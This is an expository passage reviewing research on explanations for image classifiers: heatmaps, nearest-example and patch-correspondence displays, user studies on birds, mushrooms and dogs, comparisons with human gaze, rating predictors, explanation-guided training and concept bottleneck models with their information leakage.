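Seeing the network's guess improved accuracy, but none of the heatmaps made a significant further difference. Giving the network a name and a picture worked as well as explaining it. The experiment had a 93% chance of detecting a difference of one year between two groups, so it would probably have detected a much larger effect.

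Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's guesses were to the network's. Random heatmaps did not significantly reduce trust, even when the network's guess was poor, although the data don't rule out a moderate effect. Participants rated the random maps 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for the real ones. Some noticed that the maps marked the wrong places, but one of them followed the network anyway because "the ages sound mostly correct".

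That response is sensible, because a map that marks the wrinkles around someone's eyes doesn't show how many years the wrinkles should add. Participants could only judge the number by looking at the face. The students who saw snow highlighted behind the wolves, by contrast, had to judge a whole classifier rather than a single answer, and they could recognise snow as a bad reason without knowing anything about the network's accuracy.

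### The most similar training pictures

Instead of a heatmap, an app can show pictures that it considers similar to the user's. For a photograph $x$ with predicted class $\hat y$, the nearest example is the training picture

$$\arg\min_{i\,:\,y_i=\hat y}\ \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert$$

where $\phi$ gives the network's internal features for a picture and $y_i$ is the label of training picture $x_i$. A user who gets the label "common goldeneye" would see the common goldeneyes that most resemble the duck in the photograph.

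Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, compared three such examples with heatmaps in an experiment with 320 people who were not AI experts. Participants saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence score, and decided whether the label was right. The photographs came from ImageNet, which covers many kinds of everyday objects and animals, and Stanford Dogs, which covers 120 dog breeds.

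Besides Grad-CAM, the researchers tested Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the small area of a photograph that best preserves the class score. They also tested a salient-object map, which marks the most conspicuous object in a picture without using the classifier.

| What participants saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
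| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.08% | 57.20% |

The salient-object map did not depend on the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. This agrees with the result for random heatmaps of faces. On ImageNet, people did significantly better with nearest examples than with either Grad-CAM or the salient-object map. On dogs, nearest examples and Extremal Perturbation were both significantly worse than the confidence score alone.

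These figures come from an artificial mixture in which only a third of the labels were right. Another third were ordinary mistakes, and the rest were mistakes that the researchers caused by making tiny changes to the photographs. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated how people would do on unaltered photographs with right and wrong labels in their natural proportions, where most labels are right. They compared people's performance with that of a simple rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is high enough.

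The ranking changed for ordinary dog photographs, where nearest examples gave the best result at 82.88%. The rule reached 81.14%, and the other groups did worse than that. People who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except those with salient-object maps, and accepting more labels raises accuracy when most of them are right. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, all the heatmap groups did better than people with only a confidence score, who reached 84.79%. But one of those groups saw salient-object maps, which are made without the classifier, so the improvement may not have come from information about the classifier.

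Nearest examples helped most when people could see an obvious mismatch. In one case, the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet". The nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so people could reject the label without knowing either species. Examples also helped people accept correct labels for difficult pictures. When other animals or objects partly hid an African hunting dog, close-ups of the same species showed what to look for.

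The method failed when the wrong class looked almost the same as the right one. A Gordon setter and a mountain dog can both be black and tan, and people who don't know the breeds may take three similar dogs as proof that the label is right. Stanford Dogs also includes both breeds of Welsh corgi, the Cardigan, which has a long tail, and the Pembroke, which usually has a very short one or none. If a classifier calls a Cardigan a Pembroke and the tail is hidden, three Pembrokes with the same ears and short legs will make the label look right. Even if the tail is visible, a user might not know that it matters.

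The experiment may understate the benefit of examples, because everyone saw a short definition and three random pictures of the predicted class before each question. The results therefore measure what the most similar pictures add to those. Among 11 machine learning researchers who did the ImageNet task, the six shown nearest examples were right 76.67% of the time and the five shown Grad-CAM 68.00%, but these groups are very small.

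Heatmaps that fit the object more closely did not reliably help people more. The correlation between this fit and people's accuracy was at most 0.22 in the dogs and ImageNet experiment, and Kim and colleagues found no meaningful relationship either. A developer who tunes a method to outline objects neatly can't assume that users will make better decisions.

### Showing which patches match

Whole pictures leave users to find the relevant details themselves. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare pictures patch by patch and show the patches they matched. One of them, CHM-Corr, works as follows:

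1. Find the 50 training pictures whose overall features are closest to those of the user's photograph.
2. Divide the photograph into 49 patches and use a separate matching network to find the corresponding patch in each training picture.
3. Estimate which patches of the photograph are important and score each training picture by its five most similar pairs:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(q_i,g_i)$$

Here $q_i$ and $g_i$ are the features of the two patches in a pair, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. The method then takes the 20 training pictures with the highest scores and predicts their most common label. It shows up to five of those with that label, with coloured boxes around the matching patches.

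The pictures on display helped to decide the label, whereas in the 2021 experiment the researchers retrieved examples after a separate network had chosen it. But the display leaves out pictures that counted as votes for another species. A label with 11 votes out of 20 could appear with the same five pictures as a label with all 20, and only the confidence score would differ.

About 60 people tested each method on CUB, with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. In the table below, "plain nearest examples" come from a classifier that compares whole pictures. The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to a classifier that is right 85% of the time, close to these classifiers' accuracy on CUB.

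| Explanation | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Accuracy in the experiment | Accuracy if 85% of labels are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% | 82.6% |
| Plain nearest examples | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% | 86.8% |
| CHM-Corr's examples with boxes | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% | 81.1% |

CHM-Corr's users caught far more mistakes than the other groups but also rejected more correct labels. Plain examples had the opposite effect. The groups judged different classifiers, which made different mistakes, so part of the difference may come from the images. A cleaner comparison showed users the same CHM-Corr examples without the boxes. Their accuracy was 65.7%, which was significantly lower, by four points, than with the boxes. On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference.

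Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plain examples mislead people because the classifier picks ones that resemble the photograph overall, even when the label is wrong. CHM-Corr's examples were more varied, and a box on the background could warn users that a match was poor. In one case, both classifiers mislabelled a phoebe as an olive-sided flycatcher. All four people who saw plain examples accepted the label, and all three who saw CHM-Corr's examples rejected it.

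Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. If 85% of labels are right, someone who accepts every label will do better than an average CHM-Corr user. Showing the boxes is better than showing no explanation only if accepting a wrong label does at least 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. This calculation assumes that people would behave as they did in the experiment, but they might trust the labels more if they knew that most were right.

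The researchers also considered accepting the classifier's high-confidence labels and giving only the rest to people. With CHM-Corr, this raised accuracy on CUB from 85.48% to 86.25%. The same arrangement with an ordinary network and no explanations reached 87.45%, so the better explanations did not make up for the weaker classifier.

### Deciding whether to pick a mushroom

Accepting a wrong label for a mushroom can be much more harmful than rejecting a right one. JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes a series of experiments based on this situation by a research group at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria. Participants used a fictitious app called Forestly, which listed the most likely species for a photograph and whether each was edible, and decided whether to pick the mushroom.

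In an online experiment with 410 people, participants made significantly better decisions when the app showed both Grad-CAM maps and similar training pictures. A short lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The explanations helped again in a test with 328 visitors to an arts festival, who searched an artificial forest for replica mushrooms. Many said afterwards that they had mostly looked at the similar pictures.

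Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, compared explanations across four groups totalling 501 people. One group saw nearest examples, another saw Grad-CAM maps, a third saw named concepts with maps of where the network had detected them, and a fourth saw no explanation. Nearest examples improved decisions the most, while Grad-CAM seemed less useful to these users than its popularity would suggest.

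The effect of the explanations varied from one mushroom to another. Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and concerning ones, such as a heatmap that highlighted the background. Explanations worked best when reassuring ones came with right predictions and concerning ones with wrong predictions. A reassuring explanation of a wrong prediction is therefore a serious risk, and a heatmap that highlights the cap and stem may look reassuring whatever the species.

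The Forestly app showed the nearest picture for each of several likely species, so users could compare them, whereas a person in the dog experiment with a wrongly labelled corgi saw only dogs of the predicted breed. This difference may have mattered, but nobody has separated its effect from that of using mushrooms instead of dogs. Participants in the mushroom experiment also needed to know only whether the mushroom was safe, not its exact species.

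### Bias, similar maps and missing knowledge

Confirmation bias explains only some of these results. It fits how often people believed wrong predictions and how readily they accepted plain nearest examples. It does not explain why people shown CHM-Corr's boxes became more sceptical, or why random heatmaps of faces did not raise trust. In the distinction task, participants had no single prediction to confirm, yet those with Grad-CAM maps picked the correct species at chance level when the network was wrong.

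The similarity of the maps better explains that result. Eriksson and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM's maps for the two most likely species looked very similar. Contrastive maps might help, but none of the experiments in this section tested them.

However, better maps would not solve the whole problem. Even if a contrastive map correctly marks a goldeneye's face patch, the user still has to know which patch shape belongs to which species. This would explain why nearest examples worked well for lorikeets and badly for similar dogs.

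Knowledge of the subject can also make a heatmap unnecessary. *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching* (Wazzan, Wright and colleagues, 2025) studied TraffickCam, a search engine that helps analysts fight human trafficking by identifying hotel rooms in photographs. It returns similar rooms, and users decide which are in the same hotel. In one version, they could open a heatmap of the regions that made two pictures similar.

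Users submitted a ranked list of hotels for each photograph. A list scored $1/r$ if the correct hotel was in place $r$, and 0 if it was missing. On two easy photographs, the average score was 1.00 with heatmaps and 0.98 without. On two hard ones, it was 0.69 with heatmaps and 0.63 without, and the difference was not significant. Users needed no expertise to compare lamps and headboards, and both pictures were already on the screen. In one published example, the heatmap marked the decorative scarves on two beds as the main similarity, but the scarves had different stripes, and the lamps outside the marked area were also different. Users had to compare the pictures themselves to see that the hotels did not match.

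The study analysed only 45 people, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Wazzan and colleagues left out seven people who had heatmaps available but never used them, which makes the two groups less comparable. Among participants who understood how image search works, those with heatmaps were less confident on the hard photographs than those without, although they did equally well. Participants who understood image search less well opened the heatmaps almost twice as often and did worse overall.

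### Explanations that users can change

A user who doubts an explanation might learn more by changing something and watching the result. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, tried this with 24 people and mock-up explanations of bird identifications. In one version, sliders hid less important regions or concepts. In another, labels appeared when the user pointed at a part of the bird. In a third, the user could change the colour or shape of six body parts from menus and see how the explanation and prediction changed.

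Participants preferred the pop-up labels to a fixed explanation, especially for learning about a new species, but half found the menus overwhelming. Two options for each of six parts made 64 possible birds, and several regions of an explanation could change at once. In 61 of 72 trials, people dealt with this by changing one part at a time and then restoring it. Six people came to understand a confusing explanation correctly through such edits. Panigrahi and colleagues did not measure whether anyone became better at spotting wrong predictions.

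In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) did measure this, in two experiments with 705 people in total. Their classifiers first detect six named concepts and then calculate the label from them. In the bird experiment, participants had to tell Le Conte's sparrows from Savannah sparrows, and the concepts included a striped chest and a white throat. One group had no help, another saw only the predicted label, a third also saw the concepts, and a fourth could switch concepts on or off and see whether the label changed. For example, if the classifier had missed a bird's striped chest, participants in the fourth group could switch that concept on.

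Someone who knows little about sparrows can check the claims in a list of concepts against the photograph, whereas a heatmap contains no such claims. Each person also saw a realistic proportion of errors, with eight right predictions and two wrong ones.

The other experiment used the same design for emails, which participants classified as legitimate or fraudulent. They were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the label alone and 83% with concepts, whether or not the concepts could be changed. The differences between the three kinds of help were not significant overall. On emails the classifier got wrong, however, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

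From both experiments, Bogani and colleagues conclude that seeing concepts, and especially being able to change them, can help people make better decisions than they do with a label alone. This happened only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to recognise and people used the controls. Participants chose whether to change a concept, so those who did may have been more careful from the start.

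## Where people look and where the model looks

Experiments on people's decisions are slow and need many participants. An easier way to judge a heatmap is to compare it with what a person would mark. For example, a birdwatcher outlines the face patch of a goldeneye, and a program calculates how well the heatmap matches the outline. A poor match could be due to the network, the heatmap method or the birdwatcher.

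### Measuring the match

A common measure is intersection over union, the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A heatmap that covers exactly one of two equally large field marks scores 0.5, compared with 0.67 on the Dice coefficient. Both measures require a threshold to turn the heatmap's gradual values into a region.

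Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven heatmap methods for CLIP. For each object in a painting, Schneider drew a box around the largest highlighted area and counted a success if its overlap (IoU) with an annotated box reached a set threshold. On one set of paintings, CLIP Surgery succeeded 52% of the time at a threshold of 0.3 and 30% at 0.5, while Grad-CAM succeeded 27% and 7% of the time. Both methods explained the same version of CLIP, so the gap comes from the methods. It doesn't show that CLIP Surgery is more faithful, because that method modifies CLIP's calculation to make a cleaner map.

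Schneider also asked 33 people to mark regions themselves and rank the seven maps by how well each matched those regions. The rankings agreed closely for the flowers in a Monet, but hardly at all for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. In Botticelli's *Lamentation*, people often marked other mourners as the Virgin Mary, so a heatmap that marked only Mary would have matched their regions badly.

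Eye tracking avoids having to ask people what matters. *Human Attention in Fine-grained Classification* (2021) recorded participants' gaze while they sorted CUB photographs of pairs of similar bird species. In 98.3% of the photographs, the body part that differed most between the two species was among the four parts participants looked at longest. This is a lenient test because CUB labels at most 15 parts, but people evidently tend to look at the part that helps tell the species apart.

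Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, treated gaze as the correct answer when they compared heatmaps from three kinds of network. The networks had learned only from class labels, so nothing in their training encouraged a match. The researchers scaled each map so that its values added up to one. If $P(u)$ is the heatmap's value at position $u$ and $Q(u)$ is the value for gaze, one of their measures is

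$$\text{CSS} = 1 - \sum_u \frac{(P(u)-Q(u))^2}{P(u)+Q(u)}$$

which is 1 for identical maps and −1 for maps that do not overlap. Another is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of values. Suppose that a picture has four regions, with heatmap values of 0.26, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.24 and gaze values of 0.26, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.24. The first measure gives 0.998, but the correlation is zero, because both maps are nearly uniform and their small peaks are unrelated. Stefani and colleagues found this combination of a near-perfect match and almost no correlation in one model's heatmaps of chest X-rays. They call what they measure fidelity to human gaze, which is a form of plausibility and not faithfulness to the model.

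### Recognising a scene from 5% of the picture

Even a close match does not show that the marked region is enough to recognise the picture. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*. They took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but the most important 5% of each.

They chose the visible part in four ways. One used where 25 people had looked while classifying the photographs, and another used the outlines those people had drawn around the most relevant area. The other two used heatmaps of a ResNet-152 network that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene. One heatmap was made with Grad-CAM and the other with XRAI, which divides the picture into segments and adds up the Integrated Gradients values in each.

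In the first experiment, 24 people saw a label, such as "desert", followed by one of these fragments, and pressed a key to say whether the two matched. Wrong labels could come from any of the other five classes, so people could often reject one without recognising the fragment. For example, they could tell that a dark square was not a desert without knowing whether it was a computer monitor. The second experiment, with 24 new people, therefore used only the most similar class as the wrong label, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network and checked whether the right class was among its top five predictions.

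| Source of the fragment | People's errors: objects | People's errors: rooms | People's errors: landscapes | Network's top-five accuracy: objects | Network's top-five accuracy: rooms | Network's top-five accuracy: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% | 0% | 5% |
| Drawn outlines | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% | 0% | 15% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% | 0% | 15% |
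| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In the second experiment, people made the fewest errors overall with fragments that other people had chosen, and neither heatmap method was consistently worse than the other. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often showed the lower part of the building and left the more recognisable top hidden. For rooms, Grad-CAM tended to show the dishes on a dining table, while XRAI picked out chair seats, table legs and dark screens. In a third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment depicted its class, and the ratings largely followed the same pattern.

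Like people, the network did better with XRAI's fragments than with Grad-CAM's on objects. It also did better with Grad-CAM on landscapes, but 15% is only three of 20 pictures. The clearest difference between people and the network was in how they did with fragments that people had chosen. For objects, gaze and drawn outlines were equally useful to people, whereas the network recognised more than twice as many objects from the outlines as from gaze. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the gaze fragments because many were scattered blobs, which people could piece together.

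The network could not recognise a single room from 5% of the picture, so the researchers enlarged the fragments. Once about a quarter of the picture was visible, the network recognised rooms best from XRAI's fragments, the kind that people had found hardest. People saw only the smallest fragments, so they might also have done better with larger fragments from XRAI.

For objects, the outlines people drew were more useful to the network than either explanation of the network. This doesn't make the outlines a faithful explanation, because an experiment with fragments shows only which regions are sufficient, not which ones the network normally uses. Müller and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which gaze maps scored higher than four heatmap methods on faithfulness to a network. The people in that study knew nothing about the network, so either the heatmaps were poor or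 the measure gave high scores to any map that marked the right part of the picture.

### Looking in order to explain

What people look at depends on their task, so there is no single map of human attention to compare with a model's. Qi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation strategies in humans versus current explainable artificial intelligence*, tracked the eyes of 62 people as they first named the object in each of 160 pictures, such as a zebra or a sofa. The participants then explained each label in writing for someone who did not know the category, such as a very young child, while their eyes were again tracked.

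For each task, a statistical model of where participants looked, and in what order, divided them into a focused group, who concentrated on part of the main object, and an explorative group, who looked at a wider area. Participants explored more when explaining than when classifying, and their strategy in one task did not predict their strategy in the other. The stripes are enough to name a zebra, but an explanation may also need the legs, ears and mane.

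Explorers and focused participants wrote different kinds of explanation. Explorers used more visual language, such as "black and white stripes", while focused participants used more words related in meaning to the label, such as "chair" for a sofa. Two computer vision experts rated how well the texts would teach a beginner on a scale from 1 to 7, and explorers' texts averaged 4.4, compared with 3.7 for focused participants' texts. Another 124 people tried to guess the label from the text alone, and they were right 63% of the time with focused participants' texts and 53% with explorers' texts. A text that helps people guess a category they already know does not necessarily teach that category well to a beginner. However, the teaching scores are the experts' opinions, and the texts were not tested on beginners.

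Qi and colleagues then compared people's gaze with heatmaps of a ResNet-50 network. Besides Grad-CAM, they used RISE, which hides random parts of a picture and records how the class probability changes, and a version of RISE that corrects for some pixels being visible more often than others. All three kinds of heatmap most resembled the gaze of explorers explaining a label. Corrected RISE matched best, followed by ordinary RISE and then Grad-CAM.

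The researchers suggest that RISE resembles human explanation because both rely on observable causes. The evidence for this is limited, since they compared only one family of masking methods with one gradient method, and the two also differ in how widely they spread their highlights. As a control, the study also included a hand-drawn outline of the object, which matched explorers' gaze better than Grad-CAM did and about as well as ordinary RISE. Only corrected RISE beat the outline. A heatmap can therefore achieve much of the measured resemblance to people just by covering the object.

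### A score that predicts ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) present PASTA (Perceptual Assessment System for explanaTion of Artificial intelligence). The system predicts how people would rate an explanation, so that developers do not have to recruit new participants for every method.

The researchers applied 20 explanation methods to 1,000 photographs and collected 633,000 ratings from 24 trained participants. Some methods produced heatmaps and others produced lists of concepts. Five people rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on six questions. The first was "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?" Other questions covered whether the explanation could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand and how much it changed when the researchers altered the photograph.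 Participants generally gave heatmaps better ratings than lists of concepts.

To predict a rating, PASTA passes the photograph with its heatmap through the image half of a model such as CLIP, which turns it into a list of numbers. If the explanation is a list of concepts instead of a heatmap, PASTA uses the text half. A small network then calculates the rating from these numbers and the class label. On new photographs and methods, the best version's predictions for the first question had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the most common human rating. A single participant's ratings had a correlation of 0.84, although that person's vote counted towards the most common rating. For the last four questions, the predictions had correlations of only roughly 0.2.

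The main limitation is that participants saw a photograph, a label and an explanation, but nothing that showed which parts of the photograph the label depended on. A better prediction would not fix this. When participants said that an explanation could be trusted, they were judging whether it looked right. If a model relied on the snow behind a wolf, a map that faithfully showed this should get a low rating on the first question, because nobody would explain "wolf" that way. The score is in effect a graded version of the Turing test that Pazzani and colleagues proposed, and an explanation can do well on it for the same wrong reasons. The study's preprint, *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024), says in its appendix that the ratings measure how an explanation fits human expectations, whereas faithfulness concerns how the model works.

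They also showed what happens when a method pursues the score. RISE normally weights each random mask by the class probability that the network gives to the masked picture. Kazmierczak and colleagues replaced this weight with

$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1-\lambda) S_{\text{proba}}$$

where $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted rating and $S_{\text{proba}}$ is the class probability. With $\lambda = 0$, the result is ordinary RISE. With $\lambda = 1$, the network's output no longer affects the weights. For one photograph of a room, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32, while a measure of faithfulness fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The new map also highlighted areas that had not mattered before and left out others that had.

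The researchers recommend combining the score with a measure of faithfulness. They also used PASTA to pick the best-rated heatmap for each photograph from a range of methods. The chosen maps had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all the maps, and the researchers conclude that ratings can improve without reducing faithfulness. But both values are correlations close to zero, so the maps had little faithfulness to begin with.

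### When the map and the expert disagree

Suppose an expert marks a goldeneye's face and the heatmap marks the ripples on the water. The network may use the ripples, in which case the heatmap is correct and the network relies on the wrong feature. Or the network may use the face, and the heatmap method has highlighted the wrong area. Müller and colleagues add that people can also be mistaken about which areas matter. They describe a 2019 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people ranked the pieces of a scene by relevance and put the main object first. Other people then recognised the scene from fewer pieces when the order came from a network's explanation than when it came from the human ranking, because the network's pieces included more of the surroundings.

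Overlap with the expert's region is low in all these cases, and a developer who discards the map for that reason will sometimes discard the only evidence of a shortcut. High overlap is no easier to interpret, because the heatmap methods that failed the test with scrambled weights still traced the outline of the bird, so they could score well on overlap even for a network that had learned nothing. The developer would learn much more by covering the ripples and running the network again, since a large drop in the network's score would show that it used them.

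For a learner, a mismatch is simpler to deal with. If the expert is right about the birds, a map that misses the field mark is a bad teaching aid, whichever part of the system caused the error. Overlap with expert regions is a reasonable first check of a teaching map, although it can't show that anyone would learn from the map.

### Training a network on the regions people mark

One way to deal with the disagreement is to change the network until its heatmaps match the expert's regions. Researchers call this explanation-guided learning. In its usual form, training minimises

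$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guide}}$$

where the first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises heatmaps that depart from the marked region, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If this works as its supporters hope, the network will be right for the right reasons, and a plausible explanation of it will also be faithful.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether the network changes along with its heatmaps. They pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs of animals and vehicles, and trained networks to name the garment. Because they built the images, they knew exactly which pixels belonged to the garment. They also added one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched the garment's class in 50%, 80% or 95%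 of the training images.

They compared four kinds of guidance, two of which act on the heatmap. *Invariance* penalises importance outside the garment, and *alignment* rewards a heatmap for having the same shape as the garment. The other two change the training pictures. *Sufficiency* trains the network to name the garment with everything else removed, and *uncertainty* trains it not to answer confidently when the garment is missing.

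The researchers then asked four separate questions about each network:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Does it resist the shortcut? | Accuracy on new images with the shortcut assigned at random |
| What does it rely on? | Accuracy with only the garment visible, minus accuracy with only the shortcut visible |
| Are its heatmaps plausible? | Share of the heatmap's total importance that falls on the garment |
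| Are its heatmaps faithful? | How much sooner the label changes when important pixels disappear first than when unimportant ones do |

For the last measure, they removed pixels in $n$ steps and calculated

$$\text{DDS} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \Bigl(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Bigr)^3 \,(U_k - I_k)$$

Here $I_k$ is 1 if the network still gives its original label after losing the most important pixels up to step $k$, and 0 otherwise. $U_k$ is defined the same way for the least important pixels. The cubed factor gives the early steps more weight. A faithful map should have a high total.

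The four measures changed by different amounts. Invariance and alignment raised the share of importance on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Sufficiency raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the networks rely more on the garment, but improved the heatmaps less. These accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the value of $\lambda$ that did best on the same test.

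Faithfulness followed neither pattern. With the background shortcut at 95%, sufficiency guidance made a ResNet-18 network more accurate and more reliant on the garment, but the faithfulness score fell for all six heatmap methods. With the coloured square at 95%, combining all four kinds of guidance improved the first three measures, but faithfulness fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues think the heatmaps had moved further towards the garment than the network's behaviour had. Before the guidance, a map that marked the coloured square could be highly faithful because the network did depend on the square.

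A heatmap can improve this way because the guidance acted on the gradient, which measures the effect of very small changes. Suppose a coloured square of strength $c$ adds $\tanh(5c)$ to a class score. At full strength, $c = 1$, the gradient is only about 0.001, so the square hardly appears in the heatmap, even though removing it would lower the score by about 1. Training that penalises the gradient on the square can push a network towards such a flat response without making it ignore the square. In the experiment, plausibility improved most for heatmap methods that also use gradients and less for LIME and occlusion, which hide larger areas.

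Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. They don't reject guidance altogether. Sufficiency worked well when they could cut the shortcut out of the picture, as with the coloured square, but much less well with the tint, which also covered the garment. They also mention a study of cracks in materials where guiding the heatmaps was useful. Its target came from the physical stress around the crack's tip instead of an outline drawn by a person.

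The experiment used artificial images with one known shortcut at a time, and results may differ for natural photographs. An outline of the whole bird also does not show which field marks distinguish it from similar birds. Training on cut-out goldeneyes would stop a network from using the ripples, but the network could still learn the white sides and ignore the face.

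## Classifiers that decide through parts and concepts people can name

A classifier can be built so that it has to calculate the label from units a person can read, such as "yellow eye" or "this patch resembles that one", which makes the explanation a step in the decision. If the design works, the explanation is faithful because the label depends on nothing else, and plausible because the units are familiar. This approach is more radical than guiding a network's heatmaps during training, which doesn't change the kind of calculation the network performs.

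### Predicting the concepts first

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the classifier into two stages:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

The first stage, $g$, turns the photograph $x$ into a score for each named concept. The second, $f$, calculates the label from those scores alone. For birds, $g$ was an Inception network with one output for each of 112 attributes from CUB, and $f$ was a linear layer with one weight for each pair of concept and species.

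In the invented example below, a concept bottleneck model chooses between the common goldeneye and Barrow's goldeneye. Each weight shown is the weight for the common goldeneye minus the weight for Barrow's.

| Concept | Score from $g$ | Difference in weights | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round face patch | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Crescent-shaped face patch | 0.70 | −3 | −2.10 |
| Black spur on the side | 0.10 | −2 | −0.20 |
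| Yellow eye | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to −1.7, so the model gives Barrow's goldeneye a probability of about 85%. The table is also a contrastive explanation, since the yellow eye, which both species have, contributes nothing. A user who can see that the patch is round can set the first score to 1 and the second to 0, which raises the sum to 2.8 and the probability of common goldeneye to about 94%.

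Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using CUB's labels instead of a person's answers. They corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only where the bird part was visible. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts. They call these results optimistic because real experts make mistakes.

The benefit of corrections depended on how the two stages had learned. In an "independent" model, $f$ learns from the true concepts. In a "joint" model, both stages learn together by minimising the error in the label plus $\lambda$ times the error in the concepts. Joint training gave the most accurate bird classifier before any corrections, but corrections helped the independent one more. On knee X-rays, a joint model with a very small $\lambda$ did slightly worse after Koh and colleagues replaced its concept scores with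 the true values, evidently because the scores no longer measured the concepts they were named after.

The design did offer some protection against shortcuts. The researchers pasted each species onto its own kind of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network got 62.7% of the labels wrong, while the concept models got 48–50% wrong. A concept such as "black wing" applies to many species and so appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

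### What a concept score can hide

The two-stage formula guarantees that the label depends only on the scores. It does not guarantee that a score contains only what its name says. Suppose that $g$ gives "yellow eye" a score of 0.99 for every common goldeneye and 0.91 for every Barrow's. Both scores correctly mean "yes", but $f$ can separate the species perfectly by the difference between them. Researchers call this information leakage. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures it for concept $i$ with

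$$\text{leakage}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i;\, y) - I(c_i;\, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

where $\hat c_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i$ is the true answer and $y$ is the species. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the species, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. In the example, the true answer reduces the uncertainty by nothing and the predicted score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also describes leakage between concepts, where the score for one concept carries information about another.

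With a long enough list, the names need not mean anything. Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how a classifier can remain accurate with a random concept layer. If an ordinary network calculates its class scores as $W\phi(x)$ from features $\phi(x)$, one can insert a layer $W_C$ of random numbers. When there are at least as many "concepts" as features, the final layer $W_F = W W_C^{+}$ will normally undo the scrambling:

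$$W_F W_C\,\phi(x) = W\phi(x)$$

Every label stays the same, although each "concept" is a random mixture of features.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, investigated how much bird classifiers depend on hidden information. They first trained classifiers using only the attributes that CUB's annotators had recorded for each photograph. The best one named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, whereas popular concept models exceed 70%. The researchers treat 37.5% as a rough reference, not a ceiling, because only one online worker annotated each photograph and a network may detect finer gradations than yes or no.

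The usual training labels contribute to the problem. To reduce noise, Koh and colleagues replaced the annotations of individual photographs with a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, whatever it shows. These labels agree with the original annotations in only about 82% of cases, yet Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. A model can do this only by predicting features that are typical of the species but absent from the picture, such as the leg colour of a swimming bird, so in effect it infers the concepts from the species.

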